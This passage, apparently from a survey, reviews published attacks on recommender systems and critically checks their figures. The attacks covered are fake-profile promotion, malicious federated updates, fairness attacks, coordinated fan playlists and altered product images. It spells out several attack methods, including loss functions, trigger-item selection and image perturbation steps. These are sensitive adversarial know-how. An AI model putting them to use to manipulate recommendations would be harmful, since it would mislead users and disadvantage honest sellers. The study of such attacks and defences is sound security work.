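Each ∂θ(l)/∂F measures the direct effect of the fake data on the parameters at one training step, and ∂Goal/∂θ(l) measures how those parameters affect the goal through all the later steps. The attacker has to store a copy of the parameters for every step, so memory and computing time grow with the length of training. Tracing back only the last few steps takes less memory and time.

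On artificial data with 900 genuine users and 100 fake ones, tracing all 100 steps gave the target a hit ratio of 56.8%, and tracing about 5% of them gave 36.8%. Tracing more steps did not always help. When the surrogate was an item autoencoder (a neural network), the exact gradient did not give the best result, perhaps because a little noise helps the search escape poor solutions.

### Whether the profiles work on other recommenders

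Tang and colleagues tested how well fake profiles designed on a surrogate model work on other recommenders. Their data were check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing network, covering 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. They designed 131 fake users on a matrix factorisation model, computing gradients back through the last 10% of training, and then trained six recommenders on the real and fake data together. They promoted five venues at a time and counted a hit if any of the five appeared in a user's top 50, which makes the hit ratios higher than for a single venue.

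| Recommender under attack | Most popular 5% of venues | Less popular half of venues |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 10.1% → 14.1% | 0.05% → 1.8% |
| Item autoencoder | 10.4% → 12.7% | 0.05% → 1.4% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.8% → 12.5% | 0.2% → 1.8% |
| Variational autoencoder | 9.6% → 16.8% | 0.3% → 1.1% |
| Metric learning | 11.6% → 16.0% | 0.2% → 1.7% |
| Item-based nearest neighbours | 15.0% → 25.5% | 0.7% → 1.9% |

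The profiles worked on every recommender, though for popular venues the gain ranged from under 1 percentage point to more than 10. It was largest for item-based nearest neighbours, which works quite differently from the surrogate. A test on one recommender is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable another is. Profiles made with the older, incomplete slope did much worse in most cases.

Tang and colleagues say that the attack works less well on obscure items, although Lam and Riedl had found films with few ratings the easiest to promote. Which items gain more depends partly on the measure. For matrix factorisation, the hit ratio rose by 1.8 percentage points for obscure venues and 3.9 for popular ones, but the obscure venues' ratio grew by a factor of more than 30. For neural collaborative filtering, the obscure venues gained more even in percentage points. A seller whose product was on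 nobody's list might welcome a gain of 1.8 points, which a chain already on 10% of lists would hardly notice.

The optimised accounts were also harder to spot, since they chose venues about as popular as those genuine users chose. They did not cluster among the user vectors of a matrix factorisation model, the kind of model the attacker had used to design them, but they looked suspicious among those of the variational autoencoder. A service could therefore look for clusters in several different models, including ones that attackers are unlikely to use as surrogates.

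### Sending false updates to a federated recommender

In federated training, an attacker who controls some users' devices can choose the changes to the model that they send to the server. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PipAttack*, use this to disguise an unpopular item as a popular one. Popular items tend to have similar vectors, so the attacker trains a small neural network to guess an item's popularity from its vector. The malicious devices then propose changes that minimise

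Loss = L(score) + α × L(popularity) + γ × L(distance)

L(score) is small when the target's predicted score is high for the malicious users themselves. L(popularity) is small when the neural network classifies the target as one of the most popular items. L(distance) keeps the false changes close to the genuine changes the devices would have sent, so that the server doesn't detect them. The attacker sees the shared item vectors but not the genuine users' vectors, which never leave their devices.

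Zhang and colleagues promoted the least popular item in each data set. The attack eventually put this item among every user's five recommendations when 10% of users were malicious in a set of film ratings, and when 5% were malicious in a set of Amazon phone products. Two standard defences, which limit the effect of unusual updates, failed to prevent this on the film data when 20% of users were malicious. The recommender's accuracy stayed competitive, so a routine accuracy test might not reveal the attack.

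These results show how much an attacker gains from control over the updates, but the attack needed about 600 malicious devices among 6,039 film users, and about 660 among 13,174 phone customers. At the same proportions, an attack on a service with a million users would need 50,000 to 100,000 malicious devices. A centralised system could easily spot an item that appeared on every list. But in this design the server has no user vectors and can't compute the lists, so it would need reports from devices or complaints from users to notice the item.

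### Promotion through a second item

*IndirectAD* tries to promote items with far fewer accounts. The attacker picks a trigger item that is easier to promote to the intended audience, and includes both the trigger and the target item in the fake profiles. Since recommenders learn to associate items chosen by the same people, promoting the trigger also helps promote the target.

To choose the trigger, the attacker runs one round of optimisation for each candidate on a surrogate model and picks the candidate whose loss falls most. The attacker then optimises the fake profiles to minimise a weighted sum of two losses, one for the target and one for the trigger, with equal weights by default. Trying all 20,679 books in one data set took about 3.4 hours, while trying only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the full search's hit ratio.

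The method usually beats Tang and colleagues' attack when fake accounts make up 0.1% or 0.05% of users, but the absolute gains are small. On Amazon books, with lists of 20 and an item autoencoder, it raised the hit ratio of already popular targets from 0.54% to 0.93%, compared with 0.61% for Tang and colleagues' attack. The intended audience was a random third of the 21,965 users, so the gain from ten fake accounts was about 29 people.

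In the paper's most striking result, the hit ratio rises from 0% to 1.14% for less popular books and an audience with similar tastes. All the hit ratios in that experiment are multiples of 0.0952%, which fits an audience of about 1,050 people. If so, ten fake accounts got a book onto 12 recommendation lists, and five got it onto four.

Some gains at the lowest budget are too small to tell from chance. On a film data set, the 0.05% budget meant a single fake account. With matrix factorisation, the hit ratio rose from 5.82% to 6.20%, but the hit ratios in two sets of results with no attack, 5.36% and 5.82%, differ by more than that.

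In another experiment on the books data, the attack worked for only a few users and left the target book near the bottom of the ranking for almost everyone else. The hit ratio was 0.36%, and the target's average rank was about 20,338th out of 20,679 books.

*IndirectAD* also tests two detectors. Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. An existing detector scored at most 0.22, which is still useful to a defender because reversing its ranking would give at least 0.78. A simple detector that examines which items occur together scored 0.72. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained both items, its score fell to 0.61, but the target's hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

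### Fans who coordinate

All these attackers use fake or hijacked accounts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, study how real fans could promote a little-known artist by each adding one of the artist's songs to a playlist of their own. They tested this on a recommender that predicts the next songs in a playlist, which the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers. They trained it on a million Spotify playlists from 2010 to 2017.

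The song's position in the playlist mattered a great deal. The recommender learns which songs tend to follow which others, and nearly half the tracks in the data occur only once. If a fan puts the new song straight after the rarest track in the playlist, the data may contain no other evidence about what should follow that track. A second method, which suits larger groups, is to put the song just before a very common track. Many fans then supply the same kind of evidence, and together they can outweigh the evidence already in the data.

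Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure the result as amplification:

amplification = increase in hit ratio / share of playlists that the fans changed

When fans changed 0.02% of playlists (about 200) and placed the song after the rarest track, amplification averaged 22.8, and the song was recommended for about 0.46% of test playlists. Random placement achieved nothing at this scale. When fans changed 0.2% of playlists, careful placement gave an amplification of 10.7 and random placement gave 4.3. A larger group can therefore gain a disproportionate number of recommendations just by agreeing on a song.

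The fans need to know which tracks are rare, but public information is a good substitute for the service's own data. A group with 1% of the playlists kept over 85% of the amplification when using stream counts that Baumann and Mendler-Dünner collected from Spotify's website in 2024. These counts were at least seven years newer than the playlists, so current counts might work better on a current recommender.

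Whether this is an attack depends on the definition. By the technical definition it is poisoning, because the fans change training data to get a target item recommended, and the recommender can't distinguish their playlists from an impostor's. They also displace other artists from recommendations, and the listeners who receive the song never agreed to take part. A fan who follows an app's instruction to place a song after the rarest track isn't expressing a view about which songs go well together.

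On the other hand, the fans have real accounts, each control only their own playlist, and presumably like the song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also allow each fan to change their playlist by at most one song, a limit they call an authenticity constraint. They found that the lost recommendations were spread over songs of all levels of popularity, and that no particular artist lost heavily. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's new recommendations replaced one that the listener would have found relevant.

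The authenticity constraint limits only the size of the change, so someone running 200 fake accounts with ordinary-looking playlists could also satisfy it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that individuals with many playlists could misuse the method, and that famous artists could use it to get even further ahead. The stronger reason to treat fans differently is that each account belongs to a different person with a sincere preference. That makes their campaign closer to a petition than to ballot stuffing, although the choice of position still exploits a weakness in the recommender. The campaign does less harm if the new listeners enjoy the song, but old playlists can't show whether they would.

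### What recorded data cannot show

A simulation on recorded data measures how many lists the target reaches, but not what people do when they see it. Suppose two products each reach 1,000 lists using 58 fake accounts. If 5% of users click on the first, it gains 50 genuine clicks, which support it the next time the recommender trains. If nobody clicks on the second, a recommender that learns from ignored suggestions may start to rank it lower. Both attacks have the same hit ratio, even though the first may sustain itself while the second may fade. Because listeners' responses are uncertain, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner compute accuracy twice, once as if no listener wanted the song and once as if every listener did. The true accuracy is presumably between the two results.

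Moderation is also hard to simulate. Detectors in these experiments work from a finished table of ratings or clicks, while a live service can also check when accounts were opened, how quickly they act and which devices they share. *IndirectAD* lists the cost of opening accounts, checks on timing, bot detection and analysis of account networks among the obstacles it didn't test. A service might block half the accounts before they rate anything, or take down the product. Attackers could respond by opening more accounts or slowing down, so the final effect could be smaller or larger than one round of testing suggests.

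The recorded data may also leave out the items that attackers most want to promote. Tang and colleagues removed venues with fewer than 15 check-ins, and *IndirectAD* removed books with fewer than five reviews. Such filtering is common, but a seller's new product would start below both limits.

Finally, live services keep retraining as new genuine data arrive. *IndirectAD* partly simulates this by designing the fake profiles on half of the data and testing them on a recommender trained on all of it. But the genuine data stay fixed throughout each test, and no customer reacts to the new recommendations. An experiment like this can't show whether 58 accounts would be enough permanently, or whether an attacker would have to keep adding fake ratings every week to hold the same place.

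## Simulations of worse recommendations for a group or for everyone

In other simulations, the attacker has no target item and only tries to make recommendations worse. A small share of malicious devices can degrade a federated recommender in this way. The evidence on harming one chosen group of users is much weaker, partly because the most direct study measures the difference between groups and not the harm.

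### Disturbing every prediction

Li and colleagues used 20 million MovieLens ratings to test their availability goal, which measures an attacker's success by how far predictions move from those of a clean model. Ratings ran from −2 to 2, and in one test each fake user could rate at most 25 films.

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of fake profile. Random profiles contained random ratings of random films. Optimised profiles also covered random films, but the attacker adjusted the ratings step by step to disturb the predictions as much as possible. For disguised profiles, the attacker accepted a smaller disturbance to make the profiles look more like those of genuine users. The optimised profiles disturbed the predictions most, the disguised ones slightly less and the random ones least. Li and colleagues report the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

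The optimised profiles were easy to recognise because genuine users don't pick films at random. A statistical test on which films the accounts had rated distinguished these profiles from genuine users (p < 0.05). The test found no significant difference between the disguised profiles and genuine users (p was about 0.7), but a service could run other tests.

The graphs show a root mean square error, but like the goal itself, it measures distance from the clean model's predictions, which can be much larger than the loss of accuracy. If the clean model's typical error is e, and the attack moves predictions by a typical amount d in directions unrelated to the existing errors, then

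new error = √(e² + d²)

If e is 0.9 stars and d is 0.3 stars, the new error is 0.95 stars. The attack has moved the predictions by 0.3 stars but raised the error by only 0.05 stars.

In the same experiments, an attacker who tried only to demote one film lowered its average predicted rating from 0.8 to about −0.3. When the attacker also tried to keep other predictions unchanged, the film's rating fell only to about −0.1.

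### Malicious devices in federated recommenders

Studies of degradation in federated training usually measure accuracy by the share of users whose recommendation list includes one hidden item. The usual term in these papers is "hit ratio", but "recovery rate" avoids confusion with the reach of a target item.

In *FedAttack*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) designed what they describe as the first attack of this kind. Each malicious device computes a user vector from an ordinary user history. It marks the items that suit this user best as ignored and the items that suit the user worst as chosen. It then trains on these false examples in the normal way and sends the resulting update. The update doesn't look unusual because some honest users have scattered tastes.

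In *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) manipulate the updates directly. Their method, ClusterAttack, sorts the item vectors into a few clusters and computes updates that pull each vector towards the centre of its cluster, so that items in the same cluster get similar scores. Suppose a user's scores for four films are A 4.6, B 4.4, C 4.2 and D 3.0, with A and D in one cluster and B and C in the other. If every vector moves 90% of the way to its centre, the scores become A 3.88, B 4.31, C 4.29 and D 3.72. A drops from first place to third, and B leads C by only 0.02, so even a small later change to the model could swap them.

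The table gives recovery rates for lists of five when 1% of devices are malicious. BERT4Rec and SASRec are recommenders that use the order of a user's past choices.

| Attack | Recommender | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAttack | Neural collaborative filtering | MovieLens | 1.35% | 1.24% |
| FedAttack | BERT4Rec | MovieLens | 5.50% | 5.11% |
| ClusterAttack | Matrix factorisation | MovieLens | 3.55% | 2.45% |
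| ClusterAttack | SASRec | MovieLens | 10.81% | 6.55% |
| ClusterAttack | Matrix factorisation | Gowalla | 2.52% | 1.66% |
| ClusterAttack | SASRec | Gowalla | 3.25% | 2.22% |

ClusterAttack removed between 31% and 39% of the recovery rate. With only 0.5% of devices malicious, it still removed 15% in the one case that Yu and colleagues tested. FedAttack did less. In the first row, about seven fewer people out of nearly 6,000 got their hidden film back, and with 5% of devices malicious the rate fell to 1.09%. (Wu and colleagues' figures for BERT4Rec on Amazon beauty products contain an error. A score that gives only partial credit for places below first is higher than the recovery rate, which is impossible with one hidden item per user.)

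*UA-FedRec* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2022) attacked news recommenders, using data from 94,057 readers of Microsoft's news site. The malicious devices pushed the vectors of similar articles apart and pulled those of dissimilar articles together. They also sent changes to the user model in the opposite direction to the honest ones. They exaggerated how much data they held, because the server gives more weight to devices with more data. The average device had about three training examples, and each malicious one reported twelve.

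Yi and colleagues measure quality by AUC, the probability that an article the reader clicked scores higher than one the reader saw but didn't click. Guessing gives 50%. With 1% of devices malicious, AUC fell from 66.7% to 55.8% for one recommender and to 54.3% for another, so the attack removed about two thirds to three quarters of their advantage over guessing. The server picked 50 devices at random for each round of training, so about 60% of rounds included no malicious device. FedAttack had almost no effect in the same test. Yi and colleagues explain that it works only on recommenders that learn a separate vector for each item, whereas the two recommenders tested compute an article's vector from its title.

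### Why the usual defences struggle

A server can try to ignore unusual updates, for example by taking the median of the proposed changes instead of the mean. In Yi and colleagues' test, the median lowered AUC to 56.1% even without an attack, about as much damage as the attack had done. Honest users have such different tastes that their updates often look unusual too. Limiting the size of each update did not lower AUC without an attack, but the attack still brought it down to 57.0%. Averaging only updates that resembled one another was the best compromise, with an AUC of 65.8% without an attack and 60.3% with one.

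The median also fails for obscure items, which few devices update. If only three devices propose changes to an item and two of them are malicious, the median is a malicious value, even if 99% of all devices are honest. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* leaves a defence for such items to future work.

Yu and colleagues had more success with a defence made for recommenders. Honest devices also train the item vectors to spread out evenly. The server calculates how evenly the vectors would be spread after each proposed update, and if the updates fall into two distinct sets, it discards the smaller one. Together with a limit on update size, this kept the recovery rate under ClusterAttack at 3.45%, against 3.55% with no attack. An attacker who tried to hide by also spreading the vectors did no damage, because doing so conflicts with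 the aim of the attack. Yu and colleagues tested only this way around the defence, and other attackers may find better ones. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) describes another approach, ConDA, which estimates how much each device contributes to training and combines the updates through decentralised voting.

*CARVY-FL* (2026), a paper on federated learning in general, describes the fall in accuracy as relatively easy to detect. This is plausible for the larger effects above, but less clear for FedAttack at 1%, which lowered the recovery rate by 0.11 percentage points. If an operator checked a new sample of 6,000 users, chance would typically move the rate by about 0.15 points. A service with a million users could detect the change, but only from the devices' own reports, which malicious devices could falsify.

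### How closely this resembles misclassification

Degradation is the closest that attacks on recommenders come to untargeted misclassification, because in both cases the attacker wants errors and doesn't mind which. The methods also overlap. FedAttack swaps the labels "chosen" and "ignored", and several of the rival attacks in these studies, such as flipping labels or adding noise to updates, came from work on federated learning in general.

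The resemblance is weaker in what counts as an error. In Yu and colleagues' test of matrix factorisation, the clean recommender failed to recover the hidden film for more than 96% of users. An image classifier with that error rate would usually be useless, but a list without the hidden film may still please the user. A fall in the recovery rate is good evidence that the recommender has learned less about people's tastes, but it doesn't measure how many users would notice.

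Errors also matter more near the top of the list. Suppose a reader sees only the top five of 101 articles and would click just one of the 101. If an attack moves that article from fifth place to sixth, the reader no longer sees it, but their AUC falls only from 96% to 95%. If the attack moves it from 50th place to 90th, AUC falls from 51% to 11%, but the reader sees the same five articles. Yi and colleagues also report a measure that covers only the top five and gives more credit for higher places. It fell from 35.1 to 26.2 for the first recommender, so their attack did worsen the part of the list that readers see.

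Some corrupted data may do no harm. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, where 1% of devices were malicious, simple label flipping raised the recovery rate from 1.35% to 1.37%. They suggest that the flipped labels made the model more robust to noise in people's behaviour, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

### Groups of films and groups of users

Christakopoulou and Banerjee applied the same search for fake profiles to attacks on groups. The attacker again had 64 accounts, and also knew a tenth of each user's ratings that the recommender had not trained on. The attacker searched for profiles that would change the results on these target ratings. Christakopoulou and Banerjee then tested whether the effect carried over to another tenth, which was hidden from both the attacker and the recommender.

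The attacker first tried to lower the average predicted score for a group of films. Scores fell most, by 10.9%, for the films with the highest predictions, which are also the most likely to be on people's recommendation lists. When Christakopoulou and Banerjee grouped films by genre, scores fell most for adventure films, by 6.1%.

Next, the attacker tried to increase the prediction error. For the films that the recommender had predicted best, the error rose by as much as 59.3%, but the original error was below 0.49 stars, so the increase was less than 0.3 stars. Choosing these films exaggerates the effect, because some had small errors on the target ratings partly by luck, and almost any change to the model would have increased those errors. When Christakopoulou and Banerjee grouped films by number of ratings instead, the error rose by at most 4.2%, and the attack failed on films with fewer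 than four ratings.

With groups of users, the attacker tried to improve recommendations. One goal was to raise a group's recovery rate for lists of ten. Among age groups, users aged 7 to 19, the youngest, gained most on the target ratings, but the age groups' gains did not carry over to the test ratings. When Christakopoulou and Banerjee grouped users by activity, those with 36 to 47 training ratings gained most, but the most active users ended up with worse recommendations.

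Another goal was to make predictions equally accurate for two groups. Before the attacker added fake profiles, the average prediction error was 1.299 stars for women and 1.339 for men. Afterwards it was 1.281 for both, so the error fell for both groups and the gap almost disappeared. The attacker also closed the gap between the least and most active quarters of users, which changed the errors for everyone in between.

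These experiments show that a few fake accounts can change how well a recommender serves a group, at least on the ratings that the attacker optimises for. They are only indirect evidence that an attacker can deliberately harm a group, since Christakopoulou and Banerjee didn't try to. Work on "group attacks" doesn't always test this either. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* uses the term for promoting an item to a group, such as women, which can succeed without making the group's other recommendations worse.

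### An attack on fairness

Wang and Ge, in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, set out to make a recommender treat men and women less equally. They define unfairness as

Unfairness = |average of q(u) over group 1 − average of q(u) over group 2|

where q(u) is the quality of user u's recommendations. The attacker tries to make this number as large as possible.

The attacker doesn't know which recommender the service uses or its parameters, but can see all or part of the training data. The attacker must also know the gender of genuine users to compute the gap. Few services publish that information, so the attack is harder to carry out than "black box" might suggest.

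The attacker builds the fake profiles by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and learns from a reward:

1. A neural network picks the items for a fake account one at a time, taking into account its earlier choices and the network of links between users and items.
2. When the profile is full, a second network decides whether the account declares itself male or female.
3. From time to time, the attacker adds the fake accounts to the data and retrains a surrogate model.
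4. The reward is the gap between men and women on the surrogate, and both networks adjust to increase it.

The declared gender matters if the service trains for fairness. Wang and Ge simulate such a service by adding a penalty for any difference between the average training loss for men and for women. Suppose the loss is 0.50 for men and 0.60 for genuine women. If fake accounts with a loss of 0.10 make up a fifth of the accounts declared as female, the average for women becomes 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50. The penalty is then zero, although genuine women still have a higher loss than men. The surrogate includes the same kind of penalty, so the attacker can learn to exploit it.

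On MovieLens, Wang and Ge added 180 fake accounts, each with 160 films, to 6,040 genuine users. On data from the music service Last.fm, they added 60 fake accounts, each with 300 items, to 587 genuine users. The Last.fm attack was much larger relative to the number of genuine users, at about 10% compared with 3%.

### What a wider gap can mean

A small example shows why the gap is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the attacker wants to harm group B. The last column sets c = 1 in the formula for group harm, which subtracts any change in quality for group A from the quality that B loses. This calculation assumes that quality changes by the same amount for everyone in a group.

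| | Quality for A | Quality for B | Gap | Harm to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | |
| A gains | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| B loses | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Both lose | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Both gain | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.20 |

All four attacks triple the gap, but B loses in only two of them. The gap can also stay the same when a group is harmed. If B falls from 0.55 to 0.45 while A stays at 0.50, the gap is 0.05 both before and after.

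Wang and Ge's results include several of these cases. The table reports recommendation quality as NDCG, on a scale from 0 to 100. NDCG is higher when more of the hidden items appear in a list of 50 and when they appear nearer the top. LightGCN is a recommender that treats users and items as a network.

| Data | Recommender | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Neural collaborative filtering | 5.25 → 5.61 | 5.16 → 5.43 | 0.09 → 0.18 |
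| MovieLens | The same, trained for fairness | 4.42 → 4.68 | 4.47 → 4.76 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| MovieLens | LightGCN | 6.06 → 5.90 | 5.87 → 5.63 | 0.19 → 0.27 |
| MovieLens | The same, trained for fairness | 6.17 → 6.09 | 6.08 → 5.95 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| Last.fm | Neural collaborative filtering | 24.64 → 23.67 | 24.44 → 21.46 | 0.20 → 2.21 |
| Last.fm | The same, trained for fairness | 26.08 → 26.69 | 26.13 → 25.44 | 0.05 → 1.25 |
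| Last.fm | LightGCN | 26.01 → 23.29 | 23.86 → 19.27 | 2.15 → 4.02 |
| Last.fm | The same, trained for fairness | 23.74 → 21.08 | 23.87 → 17.67 | 0.13 → 3.41 |

The gap between men and women grew in all eight rows. Scores fell for both groups in five rows, rose for both in the first two, and rose for men but fell for women in the remaining one. In the second row, women were slightly ahead before the attack and further ahead after it. The attacker's reward used a different quality measure, F1, which combines the share of recommended items that are right with the share of right items that are recommended. By F1, the gap in the first row grew without any loss to women, whose score stayed at 2.91 while the men's rose from 3.00 to 3.14.

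The changes look even larger as percentages. For recommenders trained for fairness, Wang and Ge report that the attack increased the NDCG gap by 1,260% on average. Almost all of that increase comes from the two Last.fm cases, where the gaps started at 0.05 and 0.13.

Ranking attacks and defences by the gap can also give the wrong order. Wang and Ge adapted Tang and colleagues' promotion attack to the same goal. Against neural collaborative filtering on Last.fm, the adapted attack produced a wider gap than their own method did (3.04 against 2.21) but left women slightly better off (21.77 against 21.46). They also conclude that fairness training weakens the attack, because LightGCN's gap on Last.fm after the attack was 3.41 with fairness training and 4.02 without it. But women lost 26% of their NDCG with fairness training and 19% without it.

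The Last.fm results are still good evidence that fake profiles can make recommendations much worse for women, at least when the attacker controls a tenth of the accounts. The MovieLens changes are all below 0.4 points, and the tables don't show how much the scores vary between training runs, so some may be noise. More fake accounts didn't always help the attacker, since in a test on Last.fm, 20 widened the gap more than larger numbers did.

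Some attackers may simply want to widen the gap between groups. Wang and Ge suggest that a rival might want to damage a platform's reputation or get its owner into legal trouble, and a wide gap could do that even if nobody's recommendations got worse. To show harm to a group, a study should report the quality for each group before and after the attack, over several training runs. It should also report the effect of adding the same number of random profiles, because any new data changes the model. For LightGCN on Last.fm, the figures for each group show that the attack made recommendations worse for both, lowering NDCG by 19% for women and 10% for men.

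## Simulations of changes to an item's own image or text

Sellers on an online marketplace supply the text and picture for each of their items, so they control part of a trained model's input. This makes evasion a realistic attack, and it requires no fake accounts or malicious devices.

Pictures and text matter most for new items, which have no ratings or clicks yet. In *Adversarial Item Promotion*, Liu and Larson (2021) note that a shop could stop sellers from changing a picture once customers start interacting with the item, but this would not cover the period when the item is new. Every item starts out new, and second-hand marketplaces sell many unique items. Liu and Larson also think that large shops have too many listings, changing too fast, for people to check every picture.

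### Changing the label to change the list

Misclassification returns here as a means of promotion. Many recommenders that use pictures rely on a neural network that someone else has trained to label photos. They discard the label and keep the numbers that the network computes just before choosing it, which are called features. VBPR, a recommender that appears in most of these experiments, adds the features to ordinary matrix factorisation:

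s(u, i) = p(u) · q(i) + v(u) · Eφ(i) + constants

Here p(u) and q(i) are the usual vectors for the user and the item, φ(i) holds the features of the item's image, E reduces these features to a shorter vector, and v(u) describes the user's visual taste.

Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020), in *TAaMR*, altered pictures of items in a rarely recommended category, such as socks, so that the network labelled them as a more popular category, such as running shoes. People could still recognise the original items. The attack changed the recommendation lists of VBPR and one other recommender on two fashion datasets.

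To find out whether a changed label leads to a higher rank, one has to measure both. Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders*, did so, and Merra (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, extended the experiments to more recommenders. The steps were as follows:

1. Train the recommender on the original pictures and count how often it recommends each category.
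2. Choose a rarely recommended category and another that appears about three to four and a half times as often.
3. Alter the pictures in the rare category so that the network assigns them to the popular one.
4. Retrain the recommender on the altered pictures and count again.

The simulations altered the pictures in three ways. The one-step method changes every pixel value once, by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The ten-step method has the same limit but takes smaller steps and recalculates the best direction at each one. The third method searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The table gives Merra's results for VBPR. The last column is the average number of items from the altered category in a user's top 20.

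| Data | Method | Labels changed | Change in features | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, men's sandals | One step | 65% | 14 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Amazon, men's sandals | Ten steps | 97% | 37 | 0.65 → 1.15 |
| Amazon, men's sandals | Smallest change | 89% | 21 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Amazon, women's T-shirts | One step | 18% | 10 | 0.45 → 0.39 |
| Amazon, women's T-shirts | Ten steps | 85% | 28 | 0.45 → 0.95 |
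| Amazon, women's T-shirts | Smallest change | 89% | 21 | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| Tradesy, suits | One step | 83% | 21 | 0.42 → 0.53 |
| Tradesy, suits | Ten steps | 100% | 53 | 0.42 → 1.31 |
| Tradesy, suits | Smallest change | 100% | 26 | 0.42 → 0.46 |

On Tradesy, a second-hand fashion site, two methods changed every label, but one tripled the number of suits on people's lists and the other hardly affected it. On the Amazon data, the smallest-change method flipped 89% of the labels and the items appeared slightly less often than before. (Merra takes the figure of 1.31 to mean that every list contains a suit. It is an average, so some lists may contain several and others none.)

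Changing an item's label can have little effect on its rank because the recommender never uses the label. Suppose one feature runs from 0 for a typical sandal to 10 for a typical running shoe, and the network classifies anything above 5 as a running shoe. A method that makes the smallest change needed to flip the label would move a sandal from 4 to 5.1. If each unit of the feature adds 0.2 to the predicted score for a user who likes running shoes, the sandal's score rises by 0.22. A method that moved the feature to 9 would raise the score by 1.0. If the last item on that user's list originally scores 0.5 more than the sandal, only the larger change gets the sandal onto the list. Either change lowers the sandal's score for a user who dislikes running shoes.

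The size of the change in features, measured as a mean squared difference in thousandths, predicts the result better than the label does. The ten-step method moved the features furthest on all three data sets and gained the most places. On Tradesy, however, the smallest-change method moved the features a little further than the one-step method but gained fewer places, perhaps because it moved them in a less useful direction.

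Merra also tried image networks that had been trained to resist altered pictures, and concluded that they don't protect VBPR. The evidence for this is weak. With one such network, neither the one-step nor the ten-step method changed any labels for women's T-shirts, and the features moved less than a thousandth as far on average as in the table. Yet the number of T-shirts per list rose from 0.35 to more than 0.6. Since the features had barely changed, the rise more likely came from differences between two training runs of the same recommender. Retraining on the original pictures would have shown how much of the rise came from retraining alone. The ten-step gains in the table, of 0.50 to 0.89 items per list, are larger than this rise of about 0.3, so the altered pictures probably caused much of them.

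This attacker is stronger than an ordinary seller because it alters the pictures of a whole category at once and the recommender then retrains on them. In Anelli and colleagues' scenario, the attacker replaces the pictures on the shop's own servers. The retraining makes the experiment partly a poisoning attack.

### Aiming at the rank

Liu and Larson alter one new item's picture without using a class label, then measure how many users see the item in their top five. A conventional recommender first selects 1,000 candidate items for each user. The experiment adds the new item to these candidates, and a recommender that uses pictures ranks them all.

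The three simulated attackers differ in how much they know. The insider knows every user's vector and adjusts the pixels of the item's picture to raise its predicted scores across all users. The expert has only the image network and a picture of a popular product, such as a pair of Levi's jeans, and adjusts the pixels until the item's features resemble those of the jeans. The third attacker needs no technical knowledge and pastes a small picture of the jeans beside the item, as if suggesting an outfit.

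The table gives hit ratios for five-item recommendation lists, averaged over 1,000 new items. Liu and Larson also reran the label attack from *TAaMR* with a one-step and a multi-step method, and the last column shows the better result in each case. "Similarity" is a recommender that favours items whose pictures resemble those of the user's past choices. DVBPR is like VBPR but trains its own image network.

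| Recommender | Data | No attack | Insider | Expert | Pasted picture | Label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Amazon | 0.11% | 83.0% | 0.36% | 0.17% | 1.11% |
| Similarity | Tradesy | 0.03% | 94.0% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.22% |
| VBPR | Amazon | 0.17% | 26.8% | 1.50% | 0.27% | 0.31% |
| VBPR | Tradesy | 0.22% | 7.8% | 0.48% | 0.48% | 2.05% |
| DVBPR | Amazon | 0.10% | 72.1% | 6.46% | 1.81% | 0.80% |
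| DVBPR | Tradesy | 0.11% | 27.1% | 3.84% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The insider's results are an upper bound, since no ordinary seller can see the users' vectors. The pasted picture is the most realistic attack. At best, it raised the number of Amazon customers with a new item in their lists from about 34 to about 620, out of 34,244. On Tradesy, it did worse than no attack in two of three cases. Liu and Larson explain that the popular product they chose there, a grey coat, itself had a low hit ratio, so resembling it could help little.

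The label attack raised the hit ratio in only 5 of 12 tests. Liu and Larson conclude that attacks on the ranking are more dangerous. This is clearly true of the insider's attack but less clear for the expert's, which did worse than the better label attack in three of the six rows. That comparison favours the label attack, however, because it uses the better of two methods after the results are known. Liu and Larson also class the label attack as needing inside knowledge, because they calculated the most popular category from the training data. Merra assumes that attackers can learn which items are popular from public information, which seems reasonable, since a seller could get a fair idea from a bestseller page.

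The same experiments show again that predicted score is a poor substitute for rank. On DVBPR with the Amazon data, the expert's picture and the pasted picture raised the item's mean score by almost the same amount, 4.80 and 4.82. The expert's hit ratio was more than three times as high. On VBPR with the Tradesy data, the insider's pictures lowered the mean score by 0.79 but multiplied the hit ratio by about 35. (This result is odd, because the insider's search was supposed to maximise the total score.)

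The changes to the pictures were fairly large, up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, and visible to someone looking for them. Smaller changes often worked too, depending on the recommender. In a test on 100 of the Amazon items, the insider's hit ratio on VBPR was 29% with a limit of 4 and 36% with a limit of 32. On DVBPR, it was 0.5% with a limit of 4, 3.9% with 8 and 70% with 32. Pasting in a second product requires no hidden change, so a filter that looks for tampered pixels would miss it.

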